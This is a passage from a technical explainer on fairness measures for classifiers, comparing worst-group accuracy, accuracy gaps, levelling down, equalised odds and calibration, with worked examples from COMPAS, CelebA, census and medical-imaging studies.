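| Minimax training | 76.2% | **72.6%** | 17.1 points |
| Minimax training, equalised | 72.4% | 72.0% | **11.4 points** |
| Earlier fairness method, equalised | 62.8% | 51.5% | 17.8 points |

Equalising the minimax model narrowed its gap by almost six points but did not improve accuracy for the worst-served group, and the mean accuracy of the eight groups fell from 78.3% to 72.3%. The model in the bottom row is stronger evidence against using the gap alone, because its gap is smaller than that of equal sampling but its worst-group accuracy is 15 points lower.

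Minimax fairness works less well when applied to only one type of error. A model that never predicts reoffending has a false positive rate of zero in every group, so it is a perfect minimax solution for false positives, but it is useless. Diana and colleagues therefore also offer a relaxed version, which minimises overall error while keeping every group's rate below a chosen limit. On the Florida data, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Forcing that rate to zero raised overall error to 44%, while a limit of 5% raised it to 39%.

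### What the minimum leaves out

Worst-group accuracy does not measure accuracy on any other group, so models with group accuracies of 95/76 and 77/76 get the same score. Many minimax models can exist with different overall error, and Diana and colleagues use the relaxed version to choose the most accurate of them. Requiring Pareto optimality also rules out the 77/76 model if the 95/76 model is available.

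The minimum also ignores the size of the groups, so raising it can lower average accuracy substantially. In the intensive care results, minimax training raised worst-group accuracy by more than 53 points, but average accuracy fell by 13, so many more patients received a wrong prediction. This may be worthwhile if standard training was missing most of the patients who went on to die. But the minimum would also rise if average accuracy fell by 13 points and the worst group, containing 0.4% of patients, gained only one point.

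The lower bound also does not cover changes in the cases within a group. Jo and colleagues tested such a change in the rarest group in CelebA by training models on blond men without glasses and testing them on blond men with glasses.

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, original CelebA | Worst-group accuracy, shifted CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| PDE (adds training data in stages) | **91.0%** | 56.3% |
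| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | **72.1%** |

Group DRO's average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%, because blond men make up only about 1% of the data. PDE had the highest worst-group accuracy on the original test and the lowest of these three on the shifted one. A high worst-group accuracy on a standard benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a model will be on a slightly different sample of the same group.

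Jo and colleagues improve on group DRO by also allowing the distribution within each group to shift. During training, their algorithm moves the network's internal representation of each example in the direction that raises the loss, up to a set distance, and trains on the result. This maximum distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so it is largest for the smallest groups. The method still lost 18 points on the shifted CelebA test.

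Their Waterbirds experiment shows how label errors can hide the effect of such a shift. They restricted waterbirds on land to waterfowl in training and to seabirds in testing. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.7%, although the test should have been harder. It rose because the original dataset wrongly labels three species as waterbirds. With those labels corrected, group DRO reached 94.1% on the original test, so the shift did reduce accuracy.

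Finally, the minimum does not show which group has the lowest accuracy. Two models can both have a worst-group accuracy of 70% when one is least accurate for older women and the other for young men. An evaluator who records only the minimum cannot tell whether a new model has helped the group the old one served badly or has moved the errors to another group.

### Levelling down

The gap has the opposite weakness, because it can close when a model gets worse. This is known as levelling down. The term comes from an objection in political philosophy that if equality is valuable for its own sake, a world in which everyone is equally badly off is in some way better than an unequal world in which everyone is better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common methods for making classifiers fair routinely level down.

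Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Developers can first lower the threshold for Black patients, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point the false alarms would do too much harm to lower the threshold further. If Black patients' recall is still lower, the only way left to close the gap is to reclassify some high-risk white patients as low risk. This leaves more cancers undetected in white patients without helping any Black patients.

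Mittelstadt and colleagues trace this to how developers choose among models with equal recall across groups. Requiring equal recall doesn't set its level, so 60% for everyone satisfies the rule as well as 90%. Developers usually pick the model with the highest overall accuracy among those that satisfy it. Changing the predictions the model is least confident about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. Suppose recall is 90% for white patients and 70% for Black patients. Equalizing recall at 80% changes the least confident predictions in each group, while raising Black patients' recall to 90% requires changing predictions the model is surer about. Lowering white patients' recall by ten points therefore achieves equality with less loss of overall accuracy, but it doesn't contribute to Black patients' gain.

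Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples of two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn they used census data on income and allowed deeper decision trees than Fairlearn's guide does, so that the model could treat men and women differently. They then equalised selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the gap closed because one group's rate rose and the other's fell. The IBM example, which uses credit data, gave the same result. The toolkits usually report the difference as a single figure, which does not show which group's rate changed. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that these results alone cannot settle whether the losses were avoidable. They also cite a 2022 study of computer vision by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods reduced recall for every group.

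Results on tabular data are less bleak. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight mitigation methods on 44 tasks in areas such as income, credit, reoffending and healthcare. Disadvantaged groups usually gained. Depending on the method, their true positive rate rose by a large amount relative to the variation between runs in 22% to 88% of tasks. For advantaged groups, it fell by a similarly large amount in 25% to 63% of tasks. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum exchange rather than levelling down.

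The advantaged groups' losses were also avoidable. Applying the best method only to the disadvantaged groups preserved their gains, and the advantaged groups lost nothing. Overall accuracy was about the same as when the method was applied to everyone, and the share of people receiving the favourable decision rose by only one percentage point on average. This supports the argument that many of the losses were a by-product of how the methods pursue equality.

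The choice between a difference and a maximum affects lending policies in the same way. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) assign each group a cost for its rejected applicants, then measure unfairness either as the absolute difference between the groups' costs or as the higher of the two costs. A lender can reduce the difference by rejecting more people from the advantaged group. This doesn't change the higher cost, so a lender who minimises the maximum never lowers any group's acceptance rate.

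They then let the loans change borrowers' credit scores, which rise with repayment and fall with default. A fairer policy can end up better for the lender too. Under the maximum, this requires that lending to disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than rejecting them would. Under the difference, the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group must also exceed its loss on the advantaged one. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that when the lender's loss counts wrong decisions, accuracy can improve because applicants have become less creditworthy, presumably since clear cases for rejection are easy to get right.

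### Levelling down in a simulated audit

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured how often a smaller gap comes with a loss of accuracy. The four prediction tasks, drawn from a large US census survey, were income, employment, public health coverage and whether a person had moved home. Each task had 28 training and test splits, by year or by state, and five random seeds, for 560 combinations in total. Tomar grouped people by race, by sex and by both together, and dropped any group with fewer than 25 people in the test set. On average, about 12 of the 18 race-and-sex groups remained.

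The candidates were standard training, three methods that reweight or mix the training data, and group-specific thresholds chosen to satisfy equalised odds. Tomar also hid some of the race and sex labels from these methods, but always kept them for the evaluation. The thresholds had these average effects compared with standard training:

| Measure, across race-by-sex groups unless stated | Change |
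|---|---|
| Equalised odds gap | −8.7 points |
| Accuracy, whole population | −13.3 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | −13.3 points |
| Balanced accuracy, whole population | −5.7 points |
| Worst-group balanced accuracy | −3.2 points |

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, so it gives positives and negatives equal weight whatever the base rate. The thresholds were chosen to maximise balanced accuracy, while the other methods targeted plain accuracy. Much of the 13.3-point loss therefore reflects a different operating point, but not all of it, because balanced accuracy fell too.

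The worst-served group may not be the same before and after, so equal losses for that group and the population only suggest that the damage was spread widely. Tomar therefore followed each group from one model to the other. The hardest-hit group typically lost 7.6 points more accuracy than the population. However, choosing the largest loss among a dozen small groups exaggerates this excess, and two runs of standard training with different seeds produced an excess of 5.6 points. In balanced accuracy, the excess was 5.6 points, compared with 6.2 between reruns. Tomar concluded that the thresholds had levelled down generally rather than harming one group in particular.

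Tomar then looked at cases where a method had narrowed a gap by race or by sex by at least one point, which an auditor might report as an improvement. A case counted as a hidden regression if, among race-by-sex groups, the matching gap had widened by at least one point or worst-group accuracy had fallen by at least half a point. The thresholds had hidden regressions in 94.2% of their cases, compared with 55.0% for reruns of standard training. When Tomar repeated the audit with random forests instead of logistic regression, the result was 93.5%.

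Few of these configurations would have been released, because only 1.7% of the thresholds' improvements came within one point of standard training's accuracy, the limit in Tomar's rule for recommending a method on equalised odds. Among these 256 cases, the rate of hidden regressions was 61.7% (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 70.1%), which was not clearly different from the 55.0% for reruns. The 94.2% figure therefore describes equalised-odds thresholds with no limit on the loss of accuracy, and provides little evidence about the models that a careful auditor would approve.

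One effect did exceed the variation between reruns. Among the cases flagged for a fall in worst-group accuracy, the worst-served combination of race and sex differed from the one under standard training 73.4% of the time, compared with 58.4% for reruns alone. When several small groups have similar accuracies, the worst-served group can easily change from one run to the next, so an audit that identifies this group from a single run may be picking it by chance.

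### Relative standing and the no-harm condition

Mittelstadt and colleagues set out several egalitarian replies to the levelling-down objection. A strict egalitarian holds that inequality is bad in itself, so removing it is an improvement in one respect even if nobody gains. Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value both equality and welfare and can say that levelling down is better in one way but worse overall. Others value equality for its effects, such as less stigma or less conflict between groups.

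The accuracy gap measures how much worse a system works for one group than for another, which worst-group accuracy does not. A face-recognition lock that works for 95% of one group and 76% of another singles out the second group, and a lock that works for 76% of each group avoids that harm. Worst-group accuracy is 76% for both locks, but the gap is 19 percentage points for the first and zero for the second.

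Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such harms exist but doubt that they often justify levelling down. Making a diagnostic tool worse for some patients can itself cause resentment and loss of solidarity, and developers rarely collect evidence that the resulting equality benefits anyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider a gap useful as a sign that a system may be harming groups differently, but they object to choosing models by minimising the gap. They propose instead setting a minimum rate for every group, such as a minimum recall, and leaving groups above it alone. This constrains the worst group's figure, much as the relaxed version of minimax fairness does.

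Another answer keeps equality as a goal but forbids reaching it by doing damage. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equal expected benefit with a baseline for each group, set by what the group would receive without any fairness requirement. Tan and colleagues express the same idea as a no-harm condition on accuracy or any other measure of performance:

loss of the new model in group g ≤ loss of the standard-training model in group g, for every group g.

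If standard training produced the 90/70 model, the 95/76 model would meet the condition and the 70/68 model would fail it for both groups. Tan and colleagues use this comparison with standard training to choose among versions of a mitigation method. If some versions improve both groups, they take the one with the smallest gap. If none does, they take the smallest-gap version among those that help the worse-served group at the other's expense. If every version harms both groups, they take the one closest to standard training, because choosing by the smallest gap would select a model that guesses at random.

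The condition is only as strict as its baseline, since almost any method can avoid harm relative to a badly trained model. Tan and colleagues therefore tune standard training first. They record the best accuracy that any standard model achieves for each group, then choose as the baseline the model whose group accuracies are closest to this pair of values.

The condition can also be too strict. Compared with the 90/70 baseline, a model with accuracies of 89/85 raises the worse-served group's accuracy by 15 points and cuts the gap from 20 points to 4, but it fails because the other group loses one point. Martinez and colleagues use a weaker standard called "no unnecessary harm". It permits the 89/85 model as long as no available model is at least as good for both groups and better for one. When one group is inherently harder to predict, this standard allows unequal accuracy without requiring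 accuracy losses that benefit neither group.

Group DRO itself fails the strict condition on Waterbirds. In experiments by Jo and colleagues, it raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 90.6% compared with standard training, but lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 92.7%. Both averages use the same group weights, so at least one group must have lost 4.6 points or more. Few people would object to that trade-off in classifying bird photographs, but in cancer screening a developer would have to explain to the patients in that group why their test had become less reliable.

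## Equal accuracy compared with equalised odds

A model can have equal accuracy without equalised odds, as the screening example showed. It can also satisfy equalised odds without having equal accuracy.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equalised odds as a form of statistical independence. Among people with the same true label, the prediction must be independent of the attribute. For a binary classifier this means that

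P(predicted positive | group a, true label y) is the same for every group a,

once with y = positive and once with y = negative. The first condition equalises true positive rates. The second equalises false positive rates, and therefore true negative rates. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, note that the same criterion also goes by the name "error rate balance".

Hardt and his co-authors proposed equalised odds as an alternative to demographic parity, which requires a model to label the same share of each group positive. A perfectly accurate model fails demographic parity if base rates differ between groups, but it always satisfies equalised odds and has an accuracy gap of zero.

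They also defined a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which applies only to people with the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. People who would repay then have the same chance of getting a loan in every group, but the criterion sets no condition for people who would default. The rate it equalises depends on which outcome is coded as positive. A lender usually codes repayment as positive, so equal opportunity equalises the true positive rate. For a tool that predicts rearrest, the advantaged outcome is the negative one, so equal opportunity equalises the true negative rate.

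According to Hardt and colleagues, equalised odds "enforces that the accuracy is equally high in all demographics". This is true of accuracy among actual positives and among actual negatives, but not of a group's overall accuracy.

### How base rates enter

The link between the two criteria is the weighted average that gives a group's accuracy. With p for the base rate, T for the true positive rate and N for the true negative rate,

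acc = p × T + (1 − p) × N.

Subtracting this expression for group B from the one for group A and rearranging gives

acc(A) − acc(B) = p̄ × (T_A − T_B) + (1 − p̄) × (N_A − N_B) + (p_A − p_B) × (T̄ − N̄),

where a bar marks the simple average of the two groups' values. The first two terms come from differences in the rates that equalised odds compares. The third comes from the difference in base rates, and it remains even when both groups have identical rates, unless the model recognises positives and negatives equally well.

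In the screening example, the three terms cancel exactly. Group A's true positive rate is 55 points higher than group B's, which adds 16.5 points to its accuracy relative to B's. Its true negative rate is 15 points lower, which subtracts 10.5 points. The remaining 6 points are subtracted because group A has more sick people and the model is, on average, less accurate on sick people than on healthy ones.

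Conversely, a model can satisfy equalised odds without equal accuracy. For example, the clinic could use a different model that detects 80% of sick people and clears 60% of healthy people in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| True negative rate | 60% | 60% |
| **Accuracy** | **70%** | **62%** |

This model satisfies equalised odds, so the first two terms are zero, but the third is 40% × 20 points, which gives an accuracy gap of 8 points. Group membership doesn't change a sick person's chance of a correct result, or a healthy person's. Group A has higher accuracy only because a larger share of its members belong to the class that the model classifies more accurately.

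A useless model can produce a much larger gap in the same way. If the clinic declared everyone healthy, it would satisfy equalised odds with accuracies of 50% and 90% for the two groups. The gap of 40 points would equal the difference in base rates.

Equal accuracy and equalised odds can both hold when base rates differ between groups, but only if the true positive rate equals the true negative rate. For example, a model that is right about 75% of sick people and 75% of healthy people in each group is 75% accurate for each group, whatever share of the group is sick.

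### A bound in one direction

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, proved a limit on the accuracy gap for any binary classifier and two groups:

accuracy gap ≤ base-rate difference × balanced error + 2 × equalised odds gap.

Balanced error here means the false positive rate plus the false negative rate over the whole population. Many writers halve this sum.

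The proof splits each group's error rate into a part from false positives and a part from false negatives. It then replaces each group's false positive rate with the population's, which changes the difference between the groups' error rates by at most one equalised odds gap. Doing the same for false negatives adds at most another. The groups then differ only in their base rates, which leaves the base-rate difference multiplied by each of the two population rates. The sum of these two products is the first term of the bound.

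The bound can be very loose. For the 80/60 model it allows an accuracy gap of 24 points, three times the actual one. For the original screening model it allows 126 points, which is no limit at all. The three-term expression above gives a tighter one. Its first two terms are a weighted average of two differences, neither of which can exceed the equalised odds gap, so

accuracy gap ≤ equalised odds gap + base-rate difference × |T̄ − N̄|.

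This version gives 8 points for the 80/60 model, which is exact, and 61 for the screening model.

A small accuracy gap does not similarly limit the equalised odds gap. Two groups can have equal accuracy but very different true positive and true negative rates, because many combinations of these rates produce the same accuracy. In the fairness gerrymandering example, the accuracy gap is zero and the equalised odds gap is 100 points, the largest possible. Only high accuracy limits how much the rates can differ. If two groups have base rates of 10% and the model is 99% accurate for each, it must detect at least 90% of positives in both, so their true positive rates differ by at most 10 points.

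Zhao and colleagues tested how the two gaps behave in practice using a method that trains a network against two adversaries. One adversary tries to infer a person's group from the network's internal representation of actual positives, and the other from that of actual negatives. If both fail completely, any classifier built on the representation satisfies equalised odds. The full method also minimises balanced error instead of ordinary error, so that rare positives count as much as common negatives.

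The task was to predict from 1994 census data whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rate was 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. Two methods that aimed at equalised odds while minimising ordinary prediction error achieved small equalised odds gaps, but their accuracy still differed by about 12 points between men and women. By the identity, if equalised odds held exactly, a 12-point accuracy gap would require the false negative and false positive rates to differ by about 60 points. The models presumably missed most of the high earners because there were so few in the data.

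Minimising balanced error brought the accuracy gap close to zero at the strongest setting, but substantially increased total error. On a reoffending dataset, where positives and negatives were nearly equally common, the same method lost less accuracy than the methods it was compared with as the fairness penalty increased. The conflict between the two criteria was therefore mild where the classes were balanced, but removing it where positives were rare added a lot of error.

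### COMPAS

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, where the authorities used the tool mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters matched the scores to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a score of 5 or more (anything above "low") as a prediction of it.

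ProPublica published the four counts for each group, from which the other figures here follow.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| True positives | 1,369 | 505 |
| False negatives | 532 | 461 |
| False positives | 805 | 349 |
| True negatives | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| **Accuracy** | **63.8%** | **67.0%** |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
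| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The accuracy gap between Black and white defendants is 3.2 points, and the equalised odds gap is 21.4 points. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

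The two groups have similar accuracies because more false alarms among Black defendants nearly balance more missed cases in the other group. The difference in base rates has almost no effect. In the three-term expression, the higher true positive rate for Black defendants raises their relative accuracy by 9.0 points, their lower true negative rate reduces it by 11.7, and the difference in base rates reduces it by less than half a point.

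These errors affect different people, so it is hard to call the balance fair. A false positive may keep someone in jail who would not have been rearrested, and that person gains nothing from the tool's higher detection rate among other Black defendants. A false negative may lead to the release of someone who then harms another person.

ProPublica wrote that the algorithm correctly predicted reoffending for 59% of white defendants and 63% of Black defendants. Those figures measure the algorithm's precision, but its accuracy is slightly higher for white defendants.

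Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the tool had "accuracy equity" and "predictive parity". Accuracy equity here means that the scores separate reoffenders from other defendants about equally well in both groups, which is a measure of ranking, not of accuracy at a threshold. ProPublica's own analysis supports the claim of accuracy equity. Given two defendants, the score put the riskier one higher 62.5% of the time among white defendants and 62.3% among Black defendants. Predictive parity means equal precision, and the precisions of 63% and 59% are fairly close.

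Northpointe and ProPublica could each point to a real property of the same scores. An imperfect classifier cannot satisfy both equal precision and equalised odds when base rates differ, as Garg and colleagues explain, so Northpointe's evidence does not refute ProPublica's. A commentator quoted in ProPublica's reply to Northpointe said that the tool might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

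Northpointe also accused the reporters of neglecting base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* rejects this, citing a statistical model from the original analysis that controlled for reoffending. In that model, Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex, with the same number of prior crimes and the same record of later rearrest. The model adjusts for whether people were rearrested, but not for their probability of rearrest at the time COMPAS scored them.

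The counts are approximate. In a random sample of 400 cases, the reporters found that 3.75% matched a defendant to the wrong criminal record. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) later found an important mistake in the two-year datasets, which many fairness studies have reused.

### Differences in risk within groups

A more general objection to equalised odds underlies the argument about base rates. A rule that treats everyone at the same risk alike will have a higher false positive rate in a group with more high-risk members, because more of that group's actual negatives were high-risk people who happened not to have the outcome. This is true even though the false positive rate covers only actual negatives and the base rate does not appear in its formula.

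A lending example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that in both groups the chance of repayment depends only on income, and is 90% for people with high incomes and 40% for people with low incomes. A lender approves everyone with a high income and nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with high incomes | 80% | 30% |
| Base rate (would repay) | 80% | 55% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 49% |
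| False positive rate | 40% | 7% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 69% |

The lender ignores group membership, and people with the same income are equally likely to repay in either group, yet the equalised odds gap is 41 points. To close it, the lender would have to treat some people with the same income differently depending on their group. The 15-point accuracy gap has the same cause, so switching to equal accuracy would not avoid this objection.

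Hardt and colleagues set out a similar case and paired it with one in which equalised odds gives the intuitively right answer. In the second case, the best predictor combines a person's own record with something like the language spoken at home, which looks like profiling because the language is useful only for revealing the person's group. They then constructed numerical versions of the two cases in which the true labels, groups and scores have the same joint distribution, so no test that uses only these three can distinguish the cases.

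An equalised odds gap is evidence of a disparity but does not establish its cause, because it is calculated only from predictions, true outcomes and group membership. Worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap use only the same information, so they have the same limitation. To find the cause, an investigator also has to know what the inputs mean and how they relate to the outcome.

In the lending example, the lender turns away 51% of group B's creditworthy applicants, compared with 10% of group A's, because income is a poor guide to which low-income applicants will repay. Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds by arguing that it shifts the burden of this uncertainty from applicants to the lender, who can reduce it by collecting better information. The argument is persuasive where better information exists. If repayment is largely a matter of luck at a given income, the lender bears the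 burden but can do little to reduce it.

### Dependence on the threshold

A classifier can satisfy equalised odds at one threshold and fail it at another. ProPublica repeated its analysis counting only "high" scores, 8 or more, as predictions of reoffending. False positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The difference between the two rates was about half as large as before, but their ratio rose from about two to about three.

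Hardt and colleagues also defined a version for scores, which avoids choosing a threshold. Among people with the same true label, scores must have the same distribution in every group, so equalised odds holds at every threshold. Equivalently, the groups must have the same ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and must reach the same point on it at each threshold.

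Few scores meet this condition unaided, so Hardt and colleagues showed how to adjust the decisions afterwards:

- If the groups' curves cross at a useful point, give each group the threshold that puts it there.
- If they do not, choose at random between two thresholds for members of the better-predicted group. This reaches points below that group's curve, including points on the other group's curve.

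At each false positive rate, the adjusted classifier's true positive rate can be no higher than the lowest on the groups' ROC curves, once those curves include the points reachable by randomising between thresholds. The worst-predicted group therefore limits the result for everyone. Hardt and colleagues regard this as an incentive to improve predictions for that group. Until those predictions improve, the adjustment also levels down, because randomising makes predictions for the better-served group less reliable.

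Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy because it constrains only the true positive rate. Each group needs only a threshold that gives the chosen rate, and with continuous scores no randomisation is needed.

### Errors in the labels

Equalised odds compares people with the same true label, but the data contain only recorded labels. In the COMPAS data the label is a new arrest, which misses offences that the police never detect. ProPublica quotes an earlier study, of another risk tool, whose authors suggested that systematic bias in the justice system might distort measurements of "true" reoffending.

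Suppose a tool predicts reoffending equally well in two groups of 1,000 people. Half of each group reoffend, and the tool is right about 80% of reoffenders and 80% of everyone else. The police arrest every reoffender in group 1 but only 60% of those in group 2, regardless of their scores. The other 200 reoffenders in group 2 are recorded as not reoffending, and the tool flagged 160 of them. It also flagged 100 people who did not reoffend, so group 2's recorded false positive rate is 260 out of 700, or 37%, compared with 20% in group 1.

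The true positive rates still match at 80%, so the groups would still satisfy equal opportunity on that rate despite this particular error. They would not satisfy equal accuracy, because recorded accuracy is 80% for group 1 and 68% for group 2. Label errors can also hide a real difference. If the police in Broward County detected a larger share of reoffending by Black defendants, and detection did not depend on the scores, undetected offences would have inflated the false positive rate more for white defendants than for Black defendants, and the true difference would be larger than 21 points.

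### When robustness and equalised odds coincide

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, gave a reason beyond fairness to want equalised odds, based on performance after a subpopulation shift. They used the score version, which they call separation.

In their setting, the label helps to cause the input. For example, pneumonia and the patient's sex both affect how a chest X-ray looks. If most pneumonia patients in the training data are women, a model can improve its predictions by detecting sex from the image, but this shortcut fails in a hospital where the pattern differs.

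A model is risk-invariant if its average loss stays the same across a family of populations. In the family that Makar and D'Amour consider, the share of people with pneumonia is fixed, but the proportions of women among the sick and among the healthy can take any value. They proved two propositions:

- A model that satisfies separation is risk-invariant.
- The risk-invariant model with the lowest loss satisfies separation.

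The first claim follows from writing the average loss as a weighted average over the four attribute-label groups. Under separation, sick women and sick men have the same average loss, as do healthy women and healthy men, so changing the proportion of women among the sick or the healthy doesn't change the overall average. The second claim holds because the best invariant model estimates the chance of pneumonia using only the image features that pneumonia affects. Among people with the same true label, these features are unrelated to sex, so the predictions are too.

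When the loss is classification error, its average is the same for every mixture only if women and men have equal error rates within each label. This is equalised odds at the threshold in use, so stable accuracy and equalised odds are the same requirement in this family of populations.

If 30% of the population is sick, the 80/60 model is 66% accurate overall, however the sick and the healthy are divided between men and women. But if sickness is more common in one sex, the model is more accurate for one sex than the other.

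The propositions depend on assumptions about causes:

- Neither sex nor pneumonia causes the other, although they may be correlated.
- The image contains all the features through which pneumonia affects it, and a model can recover them without help from sex.
- Within each combination of sex and label, the kinds of cases stay the same when the population changes.

The training data must also include both sexes among the sick and the healthy, because a model can learn only from combinations that occur in training. Makar and D'Amour give examples that do not fit the setting. When a model predicts heart disease from environmental risk factors, the inputs cause the label and not the reverse. A model that diagnoses heart conditions from electrocardiograms needs to take age into account, because the same condition looks very different in a child and an adult.

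Imposing separation still generally reduces accuracy on the original population, because the most accurate model there usually uses sex as a clue. This loss disappears only when the comparison is with other models whose performance does not drop after the shift.

Makar and D'Amour tested the theory on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They kept 21,232 studies of patients who either had pneumonia or had no abnormal finding, and sampled the training data so that 90% of pneumonia patients were women and 90% of healthy patients were men. They evaluated four models on six test populations, in which the share of women among pneumonia patients ranged from 10% to 95% and always equalled the share of men among healthy patients.

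The standard network did best on the training mixture but got worse quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed. A penalty for demographic parity made the network rely on sex in the opposite direction. Two other penalties aimed at separation. One directly penalised differences between the network's internal representations of women and men within each label. The other, taken from robustness research, first reweighted the data so that sex and pneumonia were unrelated, then penalised differences between the sexes overall.

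The robustness method had the most stable loss across the six populations and the smallest departure from equalised odds, measured by average predicted probabilities. The direct penalty still left some dependence on sex. A typical training batch of 64 images contained about 19 pneumonia patients, only two of them men, and a penalty based on two men is very noisy. Reweighting also has a weakness, because it counts each man with pneumonia more than six times, and Makar and D'Amour warn that highly skewed data would make the weights unstable.

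The experiment tests the theory under favourable conditions, because the researchers created the skew by sampling and so made the shifts follow the assumed pattern. Moving to a different hospital in practice might also change the scanners or the severity of the disease, and then equalised odds in the old data would guarantee much less.

### A hybrid of worst-group training and equalised odds

A single objective can also combine worst-group training with equalised odds. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) do this in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* by adding a penalty to standard training, based on the worst group among actual positives and, separately, the worst group among actual negatives.

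For each batch of training images, the method finds the group whose sick patients have the lowest average predicted probability of disease. It adds a penalty unless that group's lowest-scoring sick patients score above the highest-scoring healthy patients from any group. It also finds the group whose healthy patients have the highest average prediction, and adds a penalty unless that group's highest-scoring healthy patients score below the lowest-scoring sick patients from any group. The method uses smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum, so that several badly ranked patients influence training instead of one. It searches a single list of groups defined by age, race or sex, but does not consider intersections of these groups.

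Group DRO would select the group with the highest overall loss. A group with many missed cases but few false alarms might not have the highest loss, but the new penalty can still identify it. The penalty also differs from a plain equalised odds constraint because it does not directly reward lowering the scores of sick patients in a better-served group.

Kurian and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 retinal maps for glaucoma and 82,282 chest X-rays for three conditions. They measured disparity by ratios:

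disparity = 1 − ½ × (lowest TPR / highest TPR + lowest FPR / highest FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. They averaged the result over age, race and sex. They measured overall performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one.

| Method | Disparity, glaucoma | AUC change | Disparity, chest X-rays | AUC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
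| Standard training | 0.354 | – | 0.254 | – |
| Group DRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| Adversarial training | 0.290 | −0.008 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| FaMI (removes demographic information) | 0.252 | −0.061 | 0.165 | −0.022 |
| Worst-group equalised odds | **0.226** | −0.006 | **0.127** | −0.007 |

The penalty cut disparity by about a third on the glaucoma data and by half on the X-rays, with almost no loss of AUC. On the glaucoma data, each half of the penalty also helped on its own. Penalising only low-scoring sick patients gave a disparity of 0.255, and penalising only high-scoring healthy patients gave 0.248. The full penalty clearly improved on standard training, but its lead over the next-best method was smaller than that method's standard error on both datasets.

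The disparity figure is based on ratios between the groups' error rates, whereas the equalised odds gap used elsewhere in this comparison is based on differences. False positive rates of 1% and 2% therefore contribute as much to the disparity figure as rates of 20% and 40%, although the differences are 1 point and 20 points. Kurian and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy or each group's separate rates, so their results show that the groups' error rates moved closer together in relative terms, but not how much the worst-served patients gained.

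## Equal accuracy compared with calibration and equal precision

A doctor or judge cannot learn from equalised odds how often predictions of a given kind turn out to be right, or whether that rate is the same for every group. Calibration measures this for scores, and precision measures it for positive decisions.

### Calibration, sufficiency and predictive parity

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines calibration within groups by sorting people into bins, each with a single score. In every group, the share of positives in a bin must equal the bin's score. If a model gives a score of 0.3 to 200 women and 300 men, 60 of the women and 90 of the men should be positive.

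Sufficiency is a weaker condition than calibration. It requires people with the same score to have the same chance of being positive in every group, even if that chance differs from the score. If 40% of the women and 40% of the men with a score of 0.3 are positive, the scores meet sufficiency at that point but are not calibrated. Chouldechova (2017) calls this weaker condition "calibration" in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Garg and colleagues note that scores that meet sufficiency can be rescaled to be calibrated.

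Predictive parity means equal precision in every group at the threshold in use. For yes/no decisions, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz treat sufficiency as predictive parity plus an equal false omission rate, which is the share of negative predictions that are wrong. The screening model fails both conditions, because its precision differs between the groups and its false omission rate is 12.5% in group A and 7.8% in group B.

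The usual summary of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, divides the range of scores into ten bins of equal width and calculates

ECE = sum over bins of (share of people in the bin) × |share positive in the bin − average score in the bin|.

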